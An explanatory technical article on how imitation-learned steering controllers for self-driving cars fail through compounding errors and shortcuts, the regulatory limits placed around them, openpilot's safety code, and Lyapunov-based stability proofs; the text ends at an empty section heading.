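# Learned steering in self-driving cars: how it is kept safe and how imitation-learned driving is validated

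## What a learned steering controller is and why small imitation errors grow

Lateral control means controlling a car's sideways position and heading, which a driver does by steering. A learned steering controller does this with a trained model, nearly always a neural network, whose output determines the steering. Engineers usually train the model by imitation learning, in which they record the actions of a human driver or an existing control program and adjust the model until it reproduces them. Dean Pomerleau used this approach as early as 1989 to build ALVINN, a small network that steered a vehicle on public roads from camera images.

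A model can match a human driver's steering to within a fraction of a degree on every recorded image and still leave the road when it drives. This happens partly because of the geometry of a moving car and partly because of how people collect the training data.

### The bicycle model

Engineers usually describe lateral control with the bicycle model, which merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one. It needs four quantities:

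- **Lateral error** (e): the sideways distance in metres between the car and the path it should follow.
- **Heading error** (ψ): the angle between the direction the car points in and the direction of the path.
- **Path curvature** (κ): one divided by the radius of the bend. It is zero on a straight road and 0.005 per metre on a bend of 200 m radius.
- **Steering angle** (δ): the angle of the front wheels relative to the car body, which is much smaller than the angle of the steering wheel in the driver's hands.

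For small angles in radians, and at speeds where the tyres hardly slip sideways, a car with speed V and wheelbase L obeys two equations:

rate of change of e = V × ψ

rate of change of ψ = V × δ / L − V × κ

A car that points away from its path drifts off it, and drifts faster at higher speed. The heading error grows whenever the car turns at a different rate from the road. To hold the bend of 200 m radius, a car with a wheelbase L of 2.8 m needs a steering angle of δ = L × κ = 0.014 radians, or 0.8°, where κ is the bend's curvature.

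A steering error builds up into a heading error, which in turn builds up into a sideways error. The car does not return to its path on its own, so at 20 m/s (72 km/h) a constant steering error of 0.1° puts it 12 cm off after one second, 50 cm after two and 1.1 m after three.

Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control*, use a fuller version that includes tyre forces, mass and rotational inertia. Its state consists of the two errors and their rates of change. Curvature is a known input, so a good controller starts steering before it reaches a bend. They note that two steering errors of equal size can have very different consequences, such as near a sharp bend or when the steering is close to its limits. The demonstrator is a model predictive controller, a program that repeatedly optimises the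 next stretch of driving and carries out only the first step. To account for the different consequences of errors during training, Vu and colleagues fix the network's steering command as that first step, let the program re-optimise the rest, and penalise the network by how much worse the resulting plan scores than the program's own.

### What the model outputs

The simplest learned output is a steering command, either an angle or the curvature the car should follow. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) uses one divided by the turning radius. This value passes smoothly through zero on a straight road, where the radius becomes infinite, and it does not depend on the car's geometry. Vu and colleagues also trained a network to return a steering command, in place of the slower optimiser.

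Many current research models output a path instead, as a list of future positions called waypoints. In *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*, Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) describe models that take camera images and a navigation command and predict waypoints at fixed intervals. A conventional tracking controller computes the control commands to follow the waypoints and carries out the first one, and then the model plans again. The researchers tested six such models, including UniAD, VAD and DiffusionDrive. However, the waypoints may not form a path a car can drive. In plans from one model, VaVAM, 44% of waypoints exceeded a limit on turning rate, acceleration or how abruptly these change. Smoothing the middle of each plan while keeping its endpoint fixed raised VaVAM's score in a driving simulator from 23.1 to 39.6.

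A whole driving policy decides on speed, lanes and turns as well as steering, and often outputs a trajectory, which is a path with times attached. In UniAD, for example, one network detects and tracks other road users, maps the road, predicts what will happen and plans. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* and find that research has moved from direct steering commands toward whole driving policies.

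It is harder to establish what runs in cars in everyday use. The well-documented case is openpilot, a driver-assistance system from the company comma.ai. According to Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, its policy takes the last two seconds of features from two cameras and returns a desired curvature and a desired acceleration. It also predicts lane lines, but only for display. The policy is modest in scope, covering lane keeping and lane changes, and its output is of the steering-command type. Carmakers and robotaxi companies publish much less. Guan and colleagues left proprietary systems out of their survey when there was too little technical detail to compare them, and the open literature does not show which kind of output steers the cars in those companies' fleets in 2026.

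### Behaviour cloning and the 2016 NVIDIA network

Behaviour cloning is imitation learning from recorded demonstrations only. Bojarski and colleagues at NVIDIA built a network that was first called DAVE-2 and later PilotNet. It is now a historical system, but it is still the easiest one to learn the method from.

The team mounted three cameras behind a windshield and recorded video together with the human driver's steering. By March 2016 they had about 72 hours of recordings, mostly from New Jersey. They kept only the stretches where the driver stayed in a lane, sampled ten images a second, and included extra images of bends so the network would not become biased toward driving straight. The network has about 250,000 parameters in nine layers: one that normalises the image, five convolutional layers that pick out visual features, and three fully connected layers that turn the features into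 a single steering number. Training minimised the mean squared difference between the network's steering and the human's.

Recordings of human driving alone would not have been enough. "The network must learn how to recover from mistakes," the team wrote, because otherwise the car slowly drifts off the road. Human drivers stay close to the middle of the lane, so their recordings contain few pictures taken from a badly placed car. The two side cameras supplied some of the missing pictures, since each records the road roughly as the central camera would if the car were further to one side. For other shifts, and for all rotations, the team warped the picture from the nearest camera as if everything below the horizon were flat ground and everything above it were infinitely far away. This distorts cars, poles and trees, but not enough to spoil the training. The team relabelled each altered picture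 with the steering that would bring the car back to the right position and direction within two seconds.

These corrections are tiny. A car that is 50 cm off course at 20 m/s can return by steering gently in for one second and gently out for another, which takes a front-wheel angle of about 0.2° under the bicycle model. The labels used to teach recovery therefore differ from those for ordinary driving by only a fraction of a degree, and an error that small looks harmless on a recording.

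The car then steered itself for about 98% of a typical local drive, by the team's own measure, which left out lane changes and turns from one road into another. The same view of a junction can call for a left or a right turn, so later systems also gave the network a navigation command. Later work still added artificially displaced examples, and *ChauffeurNet* (2018), whose learned planner also drove a real car, reports that they were critical to stop the car from veering off.

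### How copying errors compound

Suppose a cloned network is steering a car in the middle of the lane and steers 0.1° too far left. In an offline test, which compares outputs with recorded driving, this counts as a 0.1° error and does not affect the next image, which still comes from the human's drive. On the road, the next image comes from a car that is slightly further left and points slightly left. The training data contain fewer images like this, so the next output is likely to be a little worse, which moves the car to a position that is even rarer in the data. Eventually the car reaches states that no demonstrator visited, where training has barely constrained what the network does.

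Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in the training data and those the controller encounters when it drives. Snow or an unfamiliar city can cause it, and in behaviour cloning the controller's own steering also causes it.

*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect at road junctions in AlpaSim, a photorealistic simulator made from recorded drives. When a model was placed at positions the human driver had passed through, the point where it planned to be two seconds later fell outside a one-metre corridor around the human's path on 2–3% of frames. The figure was 12% when the same model had driven into the junction by itself, although only the states differed between the two tests.

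Gao and colleagues' interventions fit the two equations closely. On turns that three models normally passed, rotating the car by 4° at the junction entry made the models fail 3 of 17, 5 of 27 and 14 of 44 turns, in each case only when the rotation was toward one side. Shifting the car sideways by 5 cm caused 1 failure in 176 runs. A 5 cm shift stays 5 cm if nothing else happens, while a 4° heading error at 5 m/s adds 35 cm of sideways error every second. They also took 71 failed turns and corrected each plan by the car's current heading error, and 36 of the turns then finished without incident. Errors do not always compound, since the models also drift on straight road but most of them steer back.

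More recordings of the same kind do not obviously help. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reports from experience that ten times more data did not resolve the problem. The paper also describes simulations that disturbed a cloned policy by forcing a 30° steering command for 0.3 seconds at a time. On the route it illustrates, the car survived the first disturbance and hit the guardrail after the second. This single example shows the mechanism but does not establish a failure rate.

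### The εT² bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010) derived an upper bound on this growth in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Suppose a drive has T steps, each with a penalty between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). If ε is the probability that the learner chooses a different action from the demonstrator, measured in the states the demonstrator visits, then the learner's expected total penalty exceeds the demonstrator's by at most εT².

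At each of the T steps, the learner has a chance of at most ε of making its first mistake. After that mistake it may be somewhere unfamiliar, where ε no longer applies, and in the worst case it incurs a loss of 1 at each of the remaining steps, of which there are at most T. Adding up the T chances of at most ε and multiplying by a loss of at most T gives an upper bound of εT².

With ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000, which is 33 seconds of driving at the NVIDIA system's 30 frames per second, the bound is 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000. But each step adds at most 1 to the total, so 1,000 steps can never exceed 1,000 anyway. An imitator that agrees with the human 99.9% of the time therefore gets the same guarantee as one that is wrong at every step. The bound is uninformative whenever ε is 1/T or more, as it is here. Guaranteeing at most ten bad steps would require ε = 0.00001.

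The actual number of mistakes can be lower than this upper limit. If each step carries an independent 0.001 chance of a first mistake, and every step from then on is bad, the expected number of bad steps is about 368. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a known example from sequence prediction whose formula gives about 284 mistakes for the same values. For small ε, the mistakes in that example grow in proportion to εT², so no bound of lower order can hold without further assumptions.

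### DAgger: asking the expert about the learner's own states

Ross and colleagues removed one factor of T by changing where the training data come from. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), works in rounds:

1. Train a first model on the expert's own driving.
2. Let the model drive, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done in each of those states.
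4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and go back to step 2.

In early rounds, the expert can keep partial control so that a poor first model does not fill the data with irrelevant situations.

The extra cost is then at most about uTε plus a constant, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert drives from then on. With u = 1, ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000, the uTε term is 1 bad step, compared with 1,000 in the earlier bound. With u = 5, it is 5.

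This comparison somewhat overstates DAgger's advantage. The ε in this bound is the error rate on the states the learner visits, which are harder, so it may be well above 0.001 for the same network. The bound also requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT. Finally, u is small when an expert could bring the car back within a few steps, but when one wrong action can spoil the rest of the drive, u is of order T and the bound is quadratic again.

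On a real road, DAgger also requires letting an unfinished network drive, which Goff and colleagues call costly and impractical. They train openpilot's policy in simulation instead. In place of the expert, they use a second model that also sees where the recorded human drive went next, so it can always supply a path back to that point. A purely cloned policy failed their closed-loop tests, in which the policy's outputs move the car and so change what it sees next. The deployed policies had been trained on states they reached themselves.

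Gao and colleagues took openpilot's lane-keeping model, which was not designed for junctions, and retrained 5% of its parameters. It passed 19% of the AlpaSim turns at first, 51% after training on driving logs, and 76% after DAgger. Ordinary offline training on suitable data therefore produced much of the improvement. With only 57 turns, the 95% interval for the last figure is 65% to 86%. The recorded human drives passed every turn. When the team left out the samples from the model's own states, the pass rate fell by 9 to 15 points, depending on the simulator.

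They also tried the older remedy of pushing the car off its line and labelling the steering that brings it back. The retrained model recovered from 23 of 27 deliberate deviations, while a control trained for just as long without the new data recovered from 14. But the retrained model did not improve on undisturbed turns in any of three simulators, so the errors engineers inject apparently differ somewhat from those the car makes on its own.

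Offline training can also avoid the quadratic bound. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, trace the bound to a particular way of training and analysing the learner. They use the logarithmic loss, which penalises a model for giving low probability to the demonstrator's action. If the demonstrator is deterministic, the same model acts at every step, and the class of models contains the demonstrator's exact policy, then accumulated error grows only linearly with T from recordings alone. They add that the instabilities seen in practice are probably real, and that current theory is often too coarse to explain them.

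### What changes when actions are continuous

All these bounds depend on the learner choosing exactly the demonstrator's action most of the time. That is reasonable to expect for chess moves, but a steering angle is a real number, and a network almost never reproduces it exactly.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) considers learning a function with bounded slope from n perfect samples. The typical error shrinks like 1/n, but the expected rate at which the learned output fails to match the true one exactly stays at 1. For steering, this means that Ross and Bagnell's ε is about 1 however good the network is, so their bound of εT² exceeds the largest possible cost on any drive longer than one step. The result of Foster and colleagues requires the same kind of matching.

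Measuring the distance between actions avoids that problem but exposes another. Simchowitz and colleagues construct control problems in which the demonstrator is smooth and deterministic, and disturbances die out exponentially both under the demonstrator's control and without any control. Even so, any learner that uses only demonstrations and returns a smooth, deterministic policy acting on the current state has an error that grows exponentially on some of these problems. When the policy acts for H steps, its error is at least of order 1.05^H times the error attainable on the demonstrator's data, until it reaches a ceiling. Leaving constants aside, an error of 0.001 could reach order one in 142 steps, or about 14 seconds at ten steps a second, since 1.05^142 is about 1,000. If the system may be unstable without control, the factor is 2^H for every possible learner, or 1,024 after ten steps.

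In a one-dimensional version, an offset x is multiplied at each step by either +1.05 or −1.05, and the learner adds a correction k × x without knowing the sign. The total multiplier is then k + 1.05 or k − 1.05, and for any k, one of the two has an absolute value of at least 1.05. The demonstrator knows the sign and keeps x at zero, so the recordings give the learner no information for choosing k.

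This result concerns worst cases, and nobody has shown that driving a car on a motorway is such a case. It also assumes that the learner does not know the dynamics. Simchowitz and colleagues note that with known dynamics one could restrict the search to policies that keep the system stable, and for steering, the bicycle model supplies much of that knowledge. The result does show that a better offline training procedure will not always fix the problem alone. When it does not, either the data or the form of the policy has to change.

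They also prove that plain behaviour cloning avoids exponential error growth if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path. NVIDIA's shifted images were a practical step in that direction nine years earlier. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) shows that adding noise to the demonstrator's actions during recording can be enough to prevent this growth, without repeatedly querying an expert. The paper also analyses action chunking, where the model predicts several actions at once and carries them out without new observations. Chunking prevents exponential growth if the system is stable without feedback, and a low-level controller that tracks position commands can provide that stability.

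Stability in this sense matters to the choice between outputs. A car with a fixed steering error is not stable, as the 1.1 m drift after three seconds shows. A car that tracks a given path is stable relative to that path. But a driving model repeatedly redraws the path from the car's current position, so stability relative to the plan doesn't guarantee stability relative to the road. The models that Gao and colleagues tested still run wide, even though they pass their plans to a controller.

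Measurements from robotics give little reason to expect errors to shrink on their own. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, injected small action errors into twelve simulated robot-arm tasks. States where the error clearly shrank were rare, and letting the policy replan seldom made a growing error shrink. Goyal concludes that policies need explicit training to recover from errors. The study tested robot arms rather than cars, but the cloning method is the same.

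### Shortcuts

A cloned model can also copy well for the wrong reason, by relying on something that merely accompanies the right action in the data. This is called shortcut learning, or causal confusion. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) repeats a classic example: if the camera image includes the dashboard, an imitator may learn to brake whenever the brake light is on, because the light and braking nearly always occur together in the recordings.

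A steering model can learn the shortcut of repeating the previous steering angle. Suppose a driver enters the 200 m bend and moves the front wheels from 0° to 0.8° over two seconds. At ten frames a second, a model that repeats the driver's previous angle is wrong by only 0.04° per frame. When the model drives, however, the previous angle is its own output. That angle was zero on the straight, so the model keeps it at zero and the car does not turn. The 2016 network could not learn this shortcut because its input was one image at a time, with no history.

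Removing the input that a policy wrongly relies on does not always solve the problem. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a study of drones, the policy relied on its last velocity command. When the researchers withheld the command, the policy relied on the measured velocity instead. Driving models take similar shortcuts. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) cites earlier findings that a model can reach competitive driving scores from the car's own motion and the navigation command alone, without any view of the road. Simulated training images can create another shortcut. Goff and colleagues found that shifting the viewpoint of recorded images leaves visual flaws that vary with the size of the shift, and their policy learned to infer the required correction from those flaws.

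## What it means for steering to stay within safe bounds

Engineers train a learned steering controller to drive safely and also put limits around it. There are three kinds of limits, and a controller can stay within one while violating another.

- **Command bound**: a limit on what the controller may ask of the steering system, such as a largest steering angle, a largest rate of change of that angle, or a largest torque (turning force) from the steering motor.
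- **Motion bound**: a limit on how the car moves in response. The usual quantities are lateral acceleration, which passengers feel as a sideways push in a bend, and lateral jerk, the rate at which that acceleration changes.
- **Position bound**: a limit on where the car may be, such as between the lane markings or clear of a parked van.

The bicycle model connects the first two:

lateral acceleration = V² × δ / L

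Jerk follows the same formula, with the rate of change of the steering angle in place of δ. For a wheelbase of 2.8 m, an acceleration of 3 m/s² and a jerk of 5 m/s³ correspond to these commands:

| Speed | Steering angle for 3 m/s² | Steering rate for 5 m/s³ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 4.8° | 8.0° per second |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 1.2° | 2.0° per second |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 0.5° | 0.9° per second |

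A limit on the steering command therefore has to vary with speed. A steering angle of 4.8° is harmless at 10 m/s, but at 20 m/s it would require a lateral acceleration of 12 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can hold on dry asphalt. Torque is harder to convert to lateral acceleration, because the angle a given torque produces depends on the speed, the tyres and the driver's grip on the wheel.

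Position is further removed from the command, since it depends on everything the car has done up to that moment.

### Safe sets and inevitable collision states

A car can still be inside its lane when it is already certain to leave it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "constraint set" for all the states that currently break no rule. In the paper's example, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour is still in the constraint set because it has not hit the wall yet.

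A safe set is smaller than the constraint set because it contains only vehicle states from which some permitted steering keeps the car safe from then on. The mathematical property behind it is invariance. A set of states is forward invariant under a given controller if a car that starts in the set never leaves it, and control invariant if at least one controller can achieve this within the limits of the steering system. Hobbs and colleagues define a "safe set" with respect to a particular controller, and they call the largest control invariant part of the constraint set the viability kernel. No controller can keep the car safe from a state outside this kernel.

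For a lane on a straight road, the bicycle model gives a simple safe set. A car with heading error ψ drifts toward the line at a lateral speed of V × ψ. If the controller may use a lateral acceleration of at most a to turn it back, the drift stops after a sideways distance of

(V × ψ)² / (2 × a)

A state is safe if the distance the car needs to turn back at full acceleration is no larger than its gap to the line. The safe states form a control invariant set, which means that steering can always keep a car in the set if it starts there. While the car turns back at full acceleration, the distance it still needs shrinks exactly as fast as the gap, so the car still has enough room.

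A car traveling at 20 m/s and pointing 3° outward drifts toward the lane line at 1.05 m/s. If its lateral acceleration is limited to 3 m/s², it needs 18 cm to stop the drift, so if it is only 10 cm from the line, no steering command can keep it from crossing. If the line were a wall, the car would be in what robotics researchers call an inevitable collision state, in which every permitted sequence of controls ends in a crash.

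Whether leaving the lane is inevitable depends on how much lateral acceleration and jerk are allowed. At 8 m/s², roughly the limit of tyres on dry asphalt, the same car needs only 7 cm of room and stays in its lane. With a jerk limit it needs more room, for example 45 cm if the wheels start out straight and lateral acceleration can build up at only 5 m/s³. Tightening a command or motion bound therefore shrinks the set of states from which the controller can respect the position bound.

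The safe set also depends on the accuracy of the model used to derive it. Hobbs and colleagues warn that guarantees derived from a model become invalid when the real system deviates significantly from it. On a slippery road where the tyres can supply only 2 m/s², for example, the 18 cm becomes 27 cm. Near other traffic, the safe set also depends on assumptions about what other drivers may do.

### The limits in force

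The main international rules on steering are in *UN Regulation No. 79* (2018), which authorities use to approve new types of vehicle. For a function that keeps a vehicle in its lane, the manufacturer declares a maximum lateral acceleration. This may be at most 3 m/s² at any speed for passenger cars and vans, and at most 2.5 m/s² for buses and lorries. The lateral jerk, averaged over half a second, may not exceed 5 m/s³. The driver must be able to override the steering with a force of at most 50 newtons, about the weight of a 5 kg bag.

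The regulation also bounds the car's position by forbidding it to cross a lane marking while lateral acceleration is below the declared maximum and the system is within its stated operating conditions. Between 60 and 100 km/h, the manufacturer may declare a maximum as low as 0.5 m/s². At 72 km/h, that is enough only for bends with a radius of 800 m or more. On the 200 m bend, which needs 2 m/s², such a system could run wide and still comply, but it would have to keep assisting and warn the driver once a front tyre started to cross the line.

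A later version of the regulation loosened the acceleration limit slightly. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's draft *Australian Design Rule 90/01*, which reproduces that version, lets the system exceed its declared value by up to 40% for at most two seconds, with an absolute ceiling of 3.3 m/s² for a car.

The jerk limit of 5 m/s³ is averaged over half a second, so it allows the acceleration to change by 2.5 m/s² in that time, even if nearly all of the change comes in the first tenth of a second.

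*Intelligent transport systems* (ISO 11270, 2014), the standard for lane keeping assistance, gives the same two numbers, but in ISO's drafting language only the first is a requirement and the second is a recommendation: the acceleration "shall not exceed" 3 m/s², and the half-second average of the jerk "should be limited" to 5 m/s³. The standard covers systems that help a driver who is steering, and its scope explicitly excludes automatic driving and any promise to prevent lane departures. ISO is revising it, and the working draft likewise excludes systems that take over the steering for sustained periods.

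Regulation 79 has changed since 2018. A 2025 text from the Council of the EU lists its 04 series of amendments as the version to apply. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, the responsible UN body adopted an 05 series in March 2026, partly to allow the approval of automated vehicles without manual controls. A separate UN Regulation 171 now covers systems that assist with both steering and speed while the driver remains responsible. It repeats the limits of 3 m/s² for cars and 5 m/s³.

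The exact values are contested. Minutes on GlobalAutoRegs record that AVERE, a European association for electric vehicles, proposed changes to the automatic steering rules in 2020, after one of its members reported problems with how its cars behaved. The Dutch expert replied that the regulation had not caused the problems. GlobalAutoRegs also records that AVERE made a proposal on the maximum lateral acceleration in 2021, and that the Netherlands opposed that too.

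### openpilot's safety code

openpilot shows how such limits work around a learned policy. The network does not control the steering directly. Its commands pass through separate safety code on the panda, a small device between the car and the computer that runs the network. comma.ai's post *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* describes this code as what guarantees that the driver can retake control.

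comma.ai's documentation page *Safety* gives two main requirements. The driver must be able to retake control immediately by pressing the brake pedal or the cancel button, and the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react safely. For the second, comma.ai follows the limits in ISO 11270, although that standard was written for a narrower kind of system. By its own figures, these limits mean that the car needs 0.9 seconds of maximum steering to move 1 m sideways.

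The page gives no derivation for that figure. If the jerk is held at 5 m/s³ until the acceleration reaches 3 m/s², the car takes 1.1 seconds to move 1 m. If the acceleration jumps to 2.5 m/s² at once, as the half-second average allows in principle, the car takes 0.88 seconds. The published figure is therefore close to the worst case that the standard permits.

The bounds in openpilot's safety code limit steering commands and the car's motion, but they do not guarantee that the car will stay in its lane. The comma.ai page *Limitations* warns that "unexpected steering may occur" and that openpilot may not steer around stopped vehicles, construction barriers or pedestrians.

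### Why the limits sit outside the network and assume a driver

A neural network has too many possible inputs to test them all, and retraining can change its response to any of them. A limit on the steering angle it outputs can be simple enough for engineers to test thoroughly. If c is the largest angle permitted at the current speed, the code replaces any angle above c with c and any angle below −c with −c, so the limit holds whatever the network outputs.

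Hobbs and colleagues argue for this separation in general. An outside mechanism does not become harder to check as the main controller becomes more complex, and engineers do not have to repeat the check when they change that controller. This saves a lot of work when a company retrains its driving policy often. They also caution that while such a mechanism adds confidence, engineers still need some confidence in the main controller.

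A simple outside component can enforce a command or motion bound because it needs only the command and a few measurements, such as speed and steering angle. To enforce a position bound, it would also need the locations of the lane and obstacles. In most cars that information comes from cameras and often from another neural network, so the supposedly independent check may share the weaknesses of the controller it checks. Safety filters based on barrier functions enforce position bounds, but they also need an estimate of where the car is.

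In driver assistance, the attentive driver fills this gap. UN Regulation 171 requires system actions, including those caused by failures, to remain controllable for the driver, given the driver's potential reaction time. It lists limiting the steering output as one way to achieve this, but its controllability clause does not set a reaction time in seconds. In *Safety*, comma.ai calls driver alertness "necessary, but not sufficient". A driverless car has no driver to rely on, so its approval has to rest on the complete driving system.

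### Out of the lane in one second

Whether the driver can fill that gap depends on how much time the limits leave. Suppose a car 1.9 m wide is centred in a straight lane 3.5 m wide, with 0.8 m on each side, and the network suddenly steers left as hard as the limits allow.

With a jerk of 5 m/s³, the lateral acceleration reaches 3 m/s² after 0.6 seconds. By then the car has moved only 18 cm, but it is drifting at 0.9 m/s. If t is the time in seconds after that point, its sideways movement in metres is

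0.18 + 0.9 × t + 1.5 × t²

This reaches 0.8 m at t = 0.41, so the car touches the line 1.0 second after the fault began. It is then moving sideways at 2.1 m/s, even though every command was within limits. The result does not depend on forward speed, because the limits are on lateral motion. At 20 m/s, the front wheels never turned by more than 1.2°.

The driver has less than that full second to respond. Even if the driver could apply an opposite 3 m/s² instantly, they would have to do so within 0.8 seconds to keep the car inside the line. If the steering made full use of the half-second average, the car would cross the line at 0.8 seconds instead.

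In simulator studies, drivers taking over from automation typically respond two to three seconds after a warning on average, though times vary widely between people and situations. Here there is no warning, so the driver first has to notice the fault. A driver with both hands on the wheel can feel it turn and may resist sooner than those averages suggest, but the rules do not ensure this best case. The 2018 United Nations text allows a driver to let go of the wheel for up to 15 seconds before the first warning, and the system may stay on for up to a minute.

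The essay *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* argues that reacting instantly to a vehicle's rare misbehaviour would take superhuman ability. A late reaction can also make things worse. The *LSS Test Protocol* from Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, warns that drivers who suddenly realise they are leaving the lane may panic and lose control.

This is a worst case, and ordinary copying errors are much smaller. A constant error of 0.1° at 20 m/s takes about 2.5 seconds to use up the 0.8 m, and an attentive driver would probably correct it without much thought. But a motion bound has to hold in the worst case because it is meant for times when the network fails badly.

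Even with the limit tightened from 3 m/s² to 1 m/s², the car crosses the line after 1.4 seconds. Giving the driver 2.5 seconds would require a limit of about 0.25 m/s², which is too low for the car to follow the 200 m bend at 20 m/s.

Limits like these cannot catch a failure to turn. Suppose the network keeps the wheels straight on the same bend, as the model that had learned to repeat its previous angle would do. If the bend begins abruptly, the car leaves its lane after 0.9 seconds, with its steering angle, lateral acceleration and jerk all at zero.

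### When a strict limit blocks an evasive manoeuvre

Steering limits can be too loose for the driver and still too strict for an emergency. Suppose a car at 20 m/s finds a fallen load 20 m ahead and has to move 2 m sideways, into an empty lane, to clear it. Stopping at 8 m/s² would take 25 m, so if the car only braked, it would hit the load at 32 km/h.

Steering at 8 m/s² moves the car 2 m sideways in 0.7 seconds. With another 0.2 seconds to turn the wheels, the car travels 18 m forward and clears the load. Under the lane-keeping limits, the same sideways movement takes 1.4 seconds and 29 m, so the car reaches the load after moving less than 0.8 m sideways. For a system bound by those limits, this is an inevitable collision state, although a skilled driver could still escape.

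Regulation 79 treats emergency steering as a separate function and restricts where the car may go instead of how hard it may turn. The function may act only when it detects a risk of collision, and it must not steer the car off the road or into another road user. Under the United Nations text of 2018, it also must not take the car across a lane marking, except to bring it back from a lane change or a drift. In the 3.5 m lane, it can therefore move the car sideways by at most 0.8 m, and the 2 m swerve is forbidden even though the next lane is empty. Where there is no marking, it may shift the car by at most 0.75 m.

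The restriction is easy to defend because, without it, a system that mistook a shadow for an obstacle could swerve into traffic. But it leaves larger manoeuvres to the driver, and the regulation's introduction gives avoiding an unforeseen object as a reason for overriding the system.

### What each bound guarantees

A command bound guarantees only that the steering system will not receive a command beyond the limit. It prevents sudden, violent commands but not a mild command at the wrong moment.

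If a motion bound holds, the car needs at least a known time to move a given distance sideways from a known starting state. For a car centred in an ordinary lane, this gives the driver at least about a second to react. The bound does not guarantee that the driver will use that time, or that the car's path fits the road.

Of the three bounds, only the position bound directly concerns staying in the lane or avoiding a crash. Guaranteeing it requires a controller that keeps the car inside a safe set. Checking the current position is not enough, because the car may already be unable to recover. The guarantee holds only while the estimates of the lane, the road's grip and the behaviour of other traffic are good enough.

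## Proving that a neural steering controller is stable and safe

Testing can show that a controller kept the car inside a safe set in the situations somebody tried. A proof can cover every situation in a stated range, including those nobody tried. For a neural controller in closed loop, such a proof has three parts:

- **Vehicle model**: equations that give the car's next state from its current state and the steering command, such as the bicycle model.
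- **Bounded description of the network**: a set of possible behaviours that is simple enough for algebra and certain to include what the network really does.
- **Certificate**: a function or a set of states that researchers can check over a single step and that then settles the question for all later steps.

The proof is about equations, so it applies to a real car only if four premises hold: the vehicle model matches the car, the proof covers the network that actually runs, the proved property is the one that matters on the road, and the perception system gives the network correct inputs.

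### Lyapunov functions and sector constraints

The usual certificate of stability is a Lyapunov function. This is a number V, computed from the car's state, that is zero when the car is exactly on its path and positive everywhere else. If V falls at every step, the car must approach the path. For steering, V is normally quadratic:

V(x) = xᵀPx

Here x is the list of errors and P is a symmetric matrix of weights. With only the lateral error e and the heading error ψ, V is p₁e² + 2p₂eψ + p₃ψ². The squared lateral error alone would not work, because it grows at first when a car is on its path but pointing left, however well the car steers. The p₂ term makes V larger for a car that is left of its path and pointing further left than for one that is pointing back toward it.

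To check that V falls, one needs to know what the network will do. The only nonlinear parts of a simple network are its activation functions, which turn each neuron's input v into its output w. A sector constraint replaces the exact curve with the region between two straight lines through the origin, with slopes α and β:

(w − α × v) × (β × v − w) ≥ 0

The common activation function tanh, for example, always lies between slopes 0 and 1.

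A network with one neuron shows how the pieces fit together. Suppose a car at 20 m/s receives a command every 0.1 seconds, and pretend that the network can set its heading directly, to −0.1 × tanh(e) radians. The car moves 2 m forward per step, so the next lateral error is e − 0.2w, where w = tanh(e). With V = e², the change in V is

(e − 0.2w)² − e² = 0.04w² − 0.4ew

If the car is within 1 m of its path, tanh lies between lines through the origin with slopes 0.76 and 1, so the product (w − 0.76e) × (e − w) is never negative. Adding a positive multiple of this product to the change in V gives an upper bound on that change. With a multiplier of 0.227, the bound is −0.173e² − 0.187w², which is negative whenever e is not zero. V therefore falls by at least 17% per step for every activation the constraint allows.

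For a real network, x has several entries and w has one per neuron. The change in V plus all the multiplied constraints is still quadratic, so a single matrix M describes it. The proof succeeds if some P and set of multipliers make all of M's eigenvalues negative. This condition is a matrix inequality, and standard optimisation software can search for a P and multipliers that satisfy it.

The choice of sector matters a great deal because, with slopes 0 and 1, the e² term in the example disappears and no multiplier can restore it. That sector allows a neuron whose output is always zero, and a car steered by such a network never turns back to its path.

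### Regions of attraction

Slopes such as 0.76 hold only while the car stays close to its path, so the proof must also show that the car stays there. In *Imitation Learning with Stability and Safety Guarantees*, Yin, Seiler and colleagues (2020) start from limits on the state, work out how large each neuron's input can become within them, and compute a narrower sector for each neuron. They then look for a P whose ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ 1 fits inside the limits. Because V falls, a car that starts in the ellipsoid cannot leave it, so each neuron's input stays in the range where its sector holds. The ellipsoid is part of the region of attraction, the set of states from which the car converges to its path.

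Yin and colleagues search for the network and the ellipsoid together, balancing accurate imitation against a larger ellipsoid. In their car example, a 20-neuron network copies a predictive controller on a simulated straight road. When they gave the ellipsoid five times more weight, its volume grew by about 10% and the steering matched the expert less closely. In an aircraft example, the learned controllers had larger certified regions than the expert they copied.

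With this method, the number of unknowns grows roughly with the square of the number of neurons, and solving time grows with the cube of the number of unknowns, so doubling the neurons can multiply the solving time by about 64.

### A certified copy of a predictive controller

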